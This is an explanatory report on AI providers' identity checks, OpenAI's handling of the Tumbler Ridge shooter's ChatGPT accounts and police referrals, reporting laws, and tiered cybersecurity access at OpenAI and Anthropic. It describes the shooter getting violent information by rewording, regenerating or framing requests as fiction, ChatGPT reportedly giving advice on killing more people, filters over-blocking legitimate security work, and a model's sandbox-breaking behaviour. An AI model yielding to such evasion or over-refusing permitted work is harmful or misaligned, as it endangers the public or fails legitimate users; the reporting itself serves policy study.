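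This privacy also lets a person banned by OpenAI open a new account at Anthropic. Patrick Tsang and colleagues published a possible solution in 2007. In their design, each use of a service leaves a coded ticket, and providers put the tickets of abusers on a shared list. A new user's device then proves that it produced none of the tickets on the list, without revealing which ones it did produce. The check takes longer as the list grows. If each entry took a thousandth of a second, a list as long as Anthropic's 11.4 million bans would take more than three hours. Later designs are much faster.

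Harder problems concern people and institutions. An abuser could buy or borrow somebody else's credential. Someone with credentials from two issuers could use the second after being banned under the first. People who lost their phones would need new credentials, and a careless replacement process would let banned users back in. Everyone would also have to trust the issuers. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, issues credentials after scanning people's irises, and in 2024 regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop collecting scans.

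Police also can't get a name from an anonymous credential. The issuer could keep a way to identify the holder under a court order, but hackers or an abusive government might use it too. These credentials are therefore better suited to keeping out spammers and repeat offenders than to investigating a planned attack.

EU law requires member states to offer their citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, which should let people prove a single fact, such as being over 18. OpenAI and Anthropic both still require a physical document, so they would have to change their rules to accept the wallet.

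### Small providers and powerful vendors

The payment company Stripe has advertised checks of an identity document and selfie at $1.50 each. At that price, a start-up with 200,000 free users would pay $300,000 to verify them all, or $3,000 to verify the 1 percent it found most suspicious. Selective checking also spares most honest users the check, but a banned person who opens a new account will not face one until something about the account looks suspicious.

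Legal risks add to the cost. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect face templates without proper consent, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. A start-up that did this to 10,000 Illinois residents could owe at least $10 million. Facebook settled a case under this law for $650 million in 2021.

Small providers will usually hire a vendor to check identities, as the largest AI companies have done. Because OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, one fault in its software could shut the same person out of both, and one breach could expose the customers of both. Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but dropped it after users objected, partly because it was backed by Peter Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, which has also invested in Anthropic. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, replied that Thiel has no role in running the company, according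 to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*.

A shared vendor could also link providers' bans, which are now separate. If Persona saw the same face at OpenAI and Anthropic, it could in principle warn one about a person the other had banned. Anthropic's terms limit its partners to verification and fraud prevention, but a vendor might argue that recognising banned users is fraud prevention. A private company would then be running a blacklist for much of the AI industry, similar to the one ChexSystems runs for US banks.

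## Reporting users to the police after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, 2026

Only the police can visit a dangerous person's home or take away a gun, though a shared blacklist might keep that person away from chatbots. In June 2025 OpenAI decided not to tell Canadian police about a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence. Eight months later that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for reporting users to the police. American law lets companies do this in an emergency but does not generally require it. Canada's government has proposed a law that leaves much of the detail to be settled later.

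### From the ban to the shooting

OpenAI's software flagged the account after the user described shootings to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes the Wall Street Journal article that revealed the case. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* reports that OpenAI's test was whether a user posed an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company found no credible or imminent planning, so it banned the account but did not contact the police. Managers and lawyers thought the messages were fantasy and worried about the user's privacy, according to 凤凰网's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026), a Chinese account of a later Journal investigation.

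Two days after the ban, the user logged in to a second account and continued having similar conversations for months. O'Leary (2026), a vice-president of OpenAI, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company did not connect this account to the banned one until after the attack. Identity checks on accounts opened after the ban would not have helped, because the second account already existed.

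On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old shooter killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five children and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school, injured 27 other people and killed herself.

Police already knew the shooter. Mother Jones (2026) reports that officers went to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms, and that they once took guns from the house, which the household later got back. She used different guns in the attack. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily. OpenAI had her chats and the police had this history, but nobody could compare the two. With both, officers might have interviewed her or asked a court for a warrant to remove any guns, which Canadian law allows when a person's access to weapons endangers others. They might also have visited and found no grounds to act.

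The contents of the chats came out months after the attack. In September 2026 a second *Mother Jones* article, *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026), reported that the shooter had imagined mass murder in chats with ChatGPT for months and received advice on how to kill more people. In December the Journal published an analysis of more than 28,000 messages from the two accounts, going back to August 2023. The shooter had imagined mass shootings in at least 39 conversations. ChatGPT had tried to dissuade her in more than 2,000 messages, but she sometimes got information about violence by rewording a question, asking for a new answer or presenting the request as fiction.

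In its defence, OpenAI says it counted more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 suggestions that she seek professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). But a long run of refusals is also a warning sign that software can detect by counting, and it would have been visible on the second account even if nobody had linked that account to the first.

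### OpenAI's new criteria and its referrals

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI published a summary of its referral policy, which still required an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The company said it was not referring people who threatened only themselves, because ChatGPT conversations are so private.

O'Leary's letter of February 26, 2026 describes looser criteria that OpenAI had developed over the previous months with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a possible imminent risk. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if it discovered the account today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

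The letter suggests that OpenAI had started to change its criteria before the shooting. The new criteria could not help with a case OpenAI had already closed unless someone reopened it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Solomon said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him this work was already under way.

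In April Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The case may not have been isolated. Wells wrote in the Journal that staff had objected to the company's silence about users who described plans for real violence (*OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*).

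OpenAI has not published yearly totals of its referrals. Tim Marple, who worked on its investigations team in 2024, said the team's reports to police at that time were mainly about child exploitation, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026). On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. The company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say which countries were involved or how many cases led to arrests, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

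ChatGPT had more than 800 million users in early 2026, so 200 referrals is about one for every four million users. By contrast, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. Those reports are compulsory, so the gap suggests how much a legal duty could increase referrals, although a threat of violence takes more judgement to recognise than a known image.

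OpenAI cited two cases as evidence of success, one of them in Brazil. It told the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The man was held for 54 days, then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer says he is innocent and complains that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but a court needs both sides of the conversation to judge whether the user was planning a crime or following the chatbot's lead.

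OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. To show whether the lower threshold works, the reports would have to include how many referrals police considered serious, how many they dismissed, and how many attackers had used ChatGPT without OpenAI noticing.

### What the law allows and requires

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when American companies may disclose their users' communications. Under one exception, a provider may, but does not have to, give communications to a government agency if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure "without delay". It is unclear whether the Act covers conversations with a chatbot, since Congress had messages between people in mind.

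OpenAI's original threshold closely resembled this exception, which may be one reason it was so strict. A company that reports vaguer threats runs a greater risk of a user suing and arguing that there was no emergency. The Act also defines a government agency as an American one, so sending chats directly to foreign police may need another justification, such as the user's agreement to a privacy policy. Canadian privacy law has its own exception for emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or security.

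Therapists have a stronger duty in many American states. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a campus psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the student and released him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and the student killed her two months later. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Some states have adopted a similar duty, while others only permit therapists to give a warning.

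This duty usually depends on an identifiable victim. In 1980 the same court held that a county had no duty to warn local parents about a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and did so soon after the county released him. Someone who fantasises about an attack on an unspecified school presents a similar problem.

OpenAI relied on this distinction on December 7, 2026, when it asked federal courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. It argued that it does not have the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". A therapist also has clinical training and has met the patient, while OpenAI may not know the user's real name. But OpenAI had a written record of more than two years of conversations, which few therapists would have.

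European Union law already includes a reporting duty that is closer to the Canadian case. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the police or courts if it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. But a hosting service is one that stores information at its users' request, and it is not settled whether a chatbot counts.

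### The lawsuits

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints on September 2. British Columbia sued on September 21, seeking to recover the public costs of the disaster and to obtain a court order changing how OpenAI handles violent conversations.

The victims accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), alleges that a specialised safety team found a credible and specific threat and urged managers to notify the police. The September complaints also allege that the department responsible for public relations overruled the team. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that politics or public relations played any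 part.

The internal debate matters because a company's own reporting threshold does not determine its legal obligations, a point that Jeong Ho-seon, a South Korean lawyer, makes in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (2026). The plaintiffs must still persuade a court that OpenAI owed them a duty, and then prove that a referral would probably have prevented the deaths. The shooter's earlier contacts with police could help the plaintiffs, because they suggest that officers would have taken a report seriously, or OpenAI, because police had intervened before without ending the danger.

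Jeong also writes that a company that searches for dangerous conversations may face greater liability than one that never looks, because searching gives it more control over the risk. If the victims win on the ground that OpenAI had read the messages, other providers may decide to read fewer messages.

### Canada's bill and earlier American proposals

Canada's ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa within two weeks of the attack and threatened to regulate if it did not change its practices. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged the ministers to bring chatbots under a planned law on online harm. The law professor Geist (2026) objected in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that making companies responsible for reporting private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage them to watch users more closely.

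The government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful answers and have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). A crisis protocol could mean showing the user a helpline number, asking a person to review the conversation or calling the police, so the bill's effect on police referrals depends largely on the regulations that follow. The new regulator would take about 18 months to set up, so enforcement would probably not begin before 2028, even if Parliament passed the bill quickly.

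At the end of September, the bill was still a proposal. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or a separate one (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). British Columbia's attorney general asked Ottawa to go further and change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

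The US Congress considered reporting duties for violence years before the shooting. In 2015 Senators Dianne Feinstein and Richard Burr proposed that internet companies report terrorist activity once they knew about it, much as they report child sexual abuse material. In 2020 Senators Joe Manchin and John Cornyn went further with the See Something, Say Something Online Act, which would have required platforms to report content connected with violent crime, terrorism or serious drug offences to the Justice Department. The system was modelled on banks' suspicious activity reports. A platform that failed to report could have lost its usual legal protection for what users post.

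Congress passed neither bill. Critics argued that companies would send the government large amounts of lawful speech to protect themselves. As of December 2026, AI companies had no general duty under federal law to report planned violence.

### Incident reports are a different duty

Several new laws require AI developers to send incident reports to a regulator. These laws would have done little to prevent the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

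California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "critical safety incidents". The main kinds are harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's files, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk means a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

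The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed or injured 35 people, used guns, and chose to act herself, so the attack falls outside the definition on several grounds. Anthropic's 2025 espionage case would probably fall outside it too, because people chose the targets and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

| Law | Deadline | Would a shooting like this trigger a report? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Almost certainly not |
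| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; ten days for a death under the code of practice | Possibly, but only after someone had died or suffered serious harm |

New York amended its law to follow California's closely, but with a shorter deadline. Illinois's law for large frontier developers takes effect in January 2027. It is also aimed at catastrophic risks, so an ordinary shooting is unlikely to count.

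The EU's definition is much wider. It includes an incident or malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to one person's death or serious harm to someone's health. If a chatbot in France gave a user advice that contributed to a fatal shooting, the model's developer might have to report it to the European Commission's AI Office. A user who described an attack but had not yet hurt anyone would not trigger this duty.

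California's 24-hour rule requires a developer to alert a suitable authority, which can be the police, but only about something that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. OpenAI has called for changes to SB 53, including a requirement to monitor models for serious incidents during training, according to its *Pacing our model development*. This monitoring would reveal more about the models' behaviour, but nothing about users who plan violence.

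### Should reporting be compulsory?

Marple told NPR that Tumbler Ridge exposed the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A company that doesn't report a threat saves its staff work and avoids angering its customers, while strangers face the danger. A Canadian law enforcement source told *Mother Jones* that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by cutting ties with the user. A legal duty to report would also apply to every provider, so a dangerous user could not switch to a more tolerant one.

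How sure a provider should be before it calls the police depends on what the police can achieve. Let *p* be the chance that a suspected user will carry out an attack, and *s* the chance that a referral would prevent it. Let *H* be the harm of an attack and *C* the harm of a needless police visit. A referral does more good than harm, on average, if

*psH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack is as bad as 1,000 needless police visits and that police prevent one in four of the attacks reported to them. The provider should then refer anyone with more than about a 0.4 percent chance of attacking, even though that could mean 250 needless visits for each real attacker. If so many reports arrive that police prevent only one reported attack in 40, the threshold rises to about 4 percent. On these assumptions OpenAI's original test was much too strict, but a very low threshold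 would make each report less useful. Nobody has good figures for *s*, the share of reported attacks that police prevent, so the right threshold is uncertain.

A needless police visit can do severe harm. About one in five people American police have shot dead since 2015 had a known mental illness, according to The Washington Post's database. Someone who writes violent messages during a breakdown may panic when armed officers arrive. Calling first or sending a mental health worker would reduce this danger where there is time. Users who are not ill can also trigger false reports. Marple mentioned people writing fiction, and researchers who invent convincing threats to test how chatbots respond.

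Violent fantasies are often legal. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the acquittal of a New York police officer whom a jury had convicted of conspiring to kidnap women. He and people he met online had discussed cooking and eating the women, but prosecutors had not proved that he meant to do it. Someone investigated over messages like these may lose a job or a relationship even without being charged.

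Fear of being reported may also make people hide their thoughts. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that introduced laws on therapists' duty to warn at different times, and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty increased homicides by about 5 percent. Patients may have confided less, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is a single study of therapists, so it is only weak evidence about chatbots. But the risk is plausible, particularly because a user can switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

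The Constitution limits what an American statute could require. As with child sexual abuse material, Congress could probably make companies report threats they already know about, but if it ordered them to search for threats, the evidence they found could be unusable in court. A duty to report only known threats avoids this problem but gives companies a reason not to look. It would also miss many business accounts, because their contracts usually keep providers from reading the conversations. One threat assessment specialist told *Mother Jones* that most of about six recent cases involving chatbots concerned possible violence at corporate workplaces.

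| Threshold | When the provider calls the police | The June 2025 account | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, as at OpenAI in June 2025 | It finds credible and imminent planning | Not referred | Misses people who never mention a time or place |
| Lower, as at OpenAI in 2026 | It sees a possible imminent risk, even without a stated target, weapon or date | Would be referred, according to OpenAI | More needless visits, and less police time for each report |
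| Statutory | The case meets a legal definition | Depends on the definition | Heavy fines encourage companies to report too much |

The main advantage of a statute is that legislators would set the reporting threshold in public, whether high or low, instead of leaving it to each company's managers. Punishing every missed case could repeat the problem seen with child abuse reports, where platforms that faced fines only for failing to report sent reports that police could not use. A more promising law would require a provider to refer a specific threat to life once a trained reviewer considers it serious, and would protect reviewers who make honest mistakes in either direction. It would also have to fund a national office that could compare the chats with police and health records. In the Tumbler Ridge case, such an office could have seen the gun violence in the chats alongside the fire, the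 hospital stay and the guns that police had once removed.

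## Tiered access for verified security professionals, 2026

A police referral helps only if the provider notices a dangerous user in time. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also adopted tiered access for cybersecurity work. Their best public models block many requests that could help a hacker, and the companies relax those blocks only for vetted security professionals. Honest professionals, some of whom compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, therefore depend on the two companies' judgement.

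### The case for differential access

Researchers call this approach differential access. A developer withholds a dangerous capability by default and gives it first to people who will use it for defence. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software that human experts have missed. If everyone gets the model at once, an extortion gang needs to find only one flaw, while the software's maker has to fix them all. If nobody gets it, hospitals will be just as exposed when a gang steals the model or an open-weight model catches up. If the software's maker gets it early, it has some time to fix the flaws before attackers can find them.

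Under this approach, developers restrict access more tightly as models become more dangerous. A developer might promote a weak tool to everyone, give a stronger one to checked users, and limit the strongest to a handful of organisations. It would choose those organisations by how safely they can handle the tool and how many other people they protect. The maker of a popular operating system does well on both criteria. A small water utility may be a likely target but have no security staff, so it might benefit more from a supplier that uses the model than from using the model directly.

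The argument assumes that the provider can tell defenders from attackers, that approved users keep thieves out of their accounts, and that defenders repair flaws, not just find them, before attackers get an equally good model. AISI found that open models trail by four to seven months on hacking tasks, which suggests that defenders have little time.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

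OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from a careful programmer or from someone planning a break-in. Individuals who verified their identity would have fewer such requests blocked. Researchers who wanted even more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

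In April OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The most thoroughly checked customers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse security work less often. In May the company announced Daybreak, a broader security initiative that CyberScoop described as a more open rival to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. OpenAI now uses the name Daybreak for the access scheme as well.

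Since August, Daybreak has had two tiers. Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Red also allows offensive work that a system's owner has authorised, such as penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

The tiers relax two different kinds of safeguard. One is a set of filters outside the model that screen requests, and the other is the model's own training to refuse. At the August launch, Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, then a leading general model, but left its trained refusals in place. Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version answered a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login:

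| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on these requests, which were mostly outside its purpose. The test did not measure how much it helps with everyday defensive work. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the specialised model OpenAI had been offering to vetted professionals, refused more than four in ten of these requests.

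Individuals must pass Persona's identity check. OpenAI also considers other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations describe their security work and may go through a separate review. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that these measures will probably not prevent all misuse.

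A verified account is worth stealing, so OpenAI announced that individual members would need a hardware security key from September 1. The key is a small device containing a secret that nobody can copy, so a thief with only the password cannot log in. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, existing members have until October 1, and members without a key go back to standard access. Those who lose all their keys and recovery codes may never regain their accounts, because support staff cannot bypass the protection.

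Under the current rules, individuals get much less access than large organisations. Individuals can apply only for Blue, which no longer relaxes the safeguards on OpenAI's strongest general models. According to OpenAI's overview of Daybreak, members need Red to get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and only organisations can apply for Red. Even organisations need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model. OpenAI says it is working to extend Blue to Astra.

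### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic began with a group it chose itself, giving 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It considered the model too dangerous for general release. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

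Anthropic admitted another 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, including power, water and healthcare companies. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Other security teams could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models.

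On October 6 Anthropic merged the two schemes. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its public models block most cybersecurity work by default, though they still help programmers write secure code. All three tiers of the new program include Mythos models. The main rules come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
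|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, writing programs that exploit flaws | Testing critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of work | Also proof of testing experience | Also authority to test such systems, and reasons why Red Team Access is not enough |
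| Approved users | No default limit; one for an individual | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| US government role | None stated | None stated | Takes part in every review |

It is unclear from Anthropic's rules what US officials check in the top tier or whether they can veto an applicant. Existing Glasswing members are moving into this tier. The US government was more involved where it had agreed to lists of partners.

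Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, attacks that overload a service, and damage to physical systems. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the program without data retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

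Like OpenAI, Anthropic worries about stolen accounts. Defense Access members must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 they cannot use them at all. Under the seven-day rule, the criminals who used a customer's stolen key to attack other organisations for about three weeks would have lost it within a week.

Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic tested the tiers on simulated multi-stage hacking operations. Safeguards blocked every attempt with the public model at the first prompt, and 46 of 50 attempts with Defense Access. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, the same number as without safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions at that level, such as deploying ransomware, but protection against much other offensive work depends on choosing members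 well and monitoring what they do.

### A small testing firm applies

A hypothetical firm with five penetration testers opened 18 months ago. It has no industry accreditation and no credit for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. Its clients, local hospitals and manufacturers, cannot apply on its behalf because Anthropic wants the outside testing firm itself to join.

The firm needs Red Team Access, so it first has to open an API or Enterprise account. Anthropic's cheaper Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access. One of the firm's administrators then submits a single application and completes Anthropic's business identity check.

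The firm must then attest that its testers log in with a phishing-resistant method, use company accounts and work on devices the firm controls. It must also attest that it restricts what its network can connect to and runs background checks on staff. A five-person firm may have to buy equipment and rewrite its procedures before it can truthfully do so.

Next comes proof of experience. An established firm can provide any one of several credentials, such as a testing accreditation or a recent CVE credit. Without one, this firm has to provide all of the following:

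- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with recognised qualifications in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

A firm can qualify if two of its testers hold the right certificates, although meeting the listed criteria does not guarantee approval. A firm that opened six months ago could not use this route, but it might qualify through another with one CVE credited in its own name. While a firm waits for a decision, Anthropic will give it Defense Access if it qualifies for that.

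Membership covers only work on the firm's own systems. To test clients' networks, which is its main job, the firm needs a second approval, normally for a "managed service". It has to explain who will operate the model and what clients will receive, and a company officer must sign off. Clients may see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. The firm can be removed from the program for serving a client before this approval arrives.

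Anthropic aims to decide on managed services in about a week. If Anthropic met its targets, the firm would therefore wait about three weeks in all, but Red Team reviews are running late. The firm must also check its client contracts, because its prompts will describe weaknesses in a hospital's network and the exemption from data retention does not cover client work.

These checks would have made the 2025 espionage campaign harder, because the hackers would have needed evidence that they worked for security firms. A criminal group could still register a company and wait a year. The US Justice Department revealed in 2018 that the criminal group FIN7 had recruited hackers through Combi Security, a front company that posed as a penetration-testing business.

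Some security professionals commit crimes themselves. In December 2025, two former employees of American cybersecurity companies pleaded guilty to taking part in ransomware attacks. One had managed responses to attacks and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims, so both would probably have looked like strong applicants for verified access.

Vetting makes monitoring easier because there are far fewer people to watch. Suppose a programme has 10,000 members and its software wrongly flags 5 percent of them, or 500 accounts. That rate is high because authorised testing looks so much like an attack. If each account takes an hour to investigate, one reviewer can finish in about three months. The error rate assumed earlier for a general chatbot was much lower, but it produced 1.2 million false flags.

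### Schemes for biology

Similar schemes exist for biology, but the companies have published much less about how they work. Anthropic announced a Life Sciences Verification Program alongside Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Approved researchers get fewer restrictions on biological work. Members of the cybersecurity program are still subject to the biology safeguards. OpenAI described a special access program for vetted life science institutions when it released GPT-5 in August 2025.

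A head start helps defenders less in biology than in software. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw on millions of computers within days, but if someone learns from a model how to make a virus more dangerous, developing and distributing a vaccine may take months or years. Approving the wrong person for access could therefore do much more lasting harm.

### What the results show

The companies have published a few figures on admissions. OpenAI said it planned to expand access to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams, but gave no exact count. Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations by June. Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it has refused, how many members it has removed for misuse, or how many approved accounts have been stolen.

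OpenAI has disclosed one group of removals. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, it withdrew Blue access from some people, but did not say how many. It apologised and asked them to apply again, without promising to restore their access. Its support staff cannot give applicants details of the checks behind a failed verification.

Available evidence suggests the filters have blocked a lot of legitimate work. In August, many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are as strong as the old ones. If so, more than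 half of the earlier blocks in those tests added no protection. Even approved members may still find permitted work blocked.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Vetted users might still get new models, since the pause concerns general release, and in that case applicants who are refused membership would lose more.

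There is better evidence that vetted defenders find flaws. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Partners might have found some of these flaws without Mythos, and the survey cannot show how many.

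Repairs are much slower. Fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Todd describes a separate analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, in which only 202 of the 2,736 findings in Anthropic's public ledger were marked as fixed. Anthropic (2026) concluded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

Attackers seem to have made little use of these flaws so far. In September, Garrity found that they had exploited only two of 300 that Anthropic or its partners had discovered. This is weak evidence that restricting access prevented attacks, because attackers normally exploit only a small share of known flaws. A better test would compare successful attacks on members with those on similar organisations still waiting for access.

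### Who gains and who waits

Established security vendors have had an advantage. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from April, while most smaller rivals could not apply for a Mythos model until October. Organisations spent the two months after the April launch lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

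The same three companies are also in OpenAI's partner programme, along with large consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG and specialist testers such as SpecterOps. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that partners can use its cybersecurity models in customer work while keeping control of the models. Ordinary Daybreak members may not use their access to serve customers. Other firms can ask to join the programme, but a small firm that has to wait may lose a contract to a partner that can already offer the model.

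Start-ups that build software face a further obstacle. Anthropic will consider products built on Defense Access if customers receive only a fixed kind of result, such as a list of suggested patches. It has no route yet for products that let customers prompt the model themselves, such as a security assistant that takes open-ended questions. This restriction makes sense for safety, because a stranger could use such a product to plan an attack without passing any check.

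Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security tools. Since August, Anthropic's Claude Security has used Mythos 5 to scan customers' code for flaws. A start-up that wants to offer a competing scanner with the same safeguards relaxed has to describe its product to Anthropic and wait for approval. Anthropic could use this process to learn about a rival's plans or delay them. There is no public evidence that either company has abused this position, but outsiders could not easily detect abuse without figures on refusals.

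Applicants outside the United States have less certain access. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. A European company that tests power grids must accept a review involving the US government to get Anthropic's top tier, and its own government may dislike that. However, Anthropic accepts some British and international credentials, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* sets out Anthropic's intention to admit more organisations outside the United States.

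Independent researchers can join only the lowest tier at either company. Some of the best people at finding security flaws work alone and earn "bug bounties", the rewards companies pay for reporting flaws. Such a researcher may have years of public results and still not qualify for Red Team Access, even though a year-old firm with two certified testers may qualify.

The companies have partly answered these complaints. OpenAI says it wants to use objective criteria and automate the process over time, because it does not think it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic accepts individuals, aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and lets rejected applicants reapply after a week, which is much faster than most professional licensing. It also publishes a list of evidence so applicants know what to prepare.

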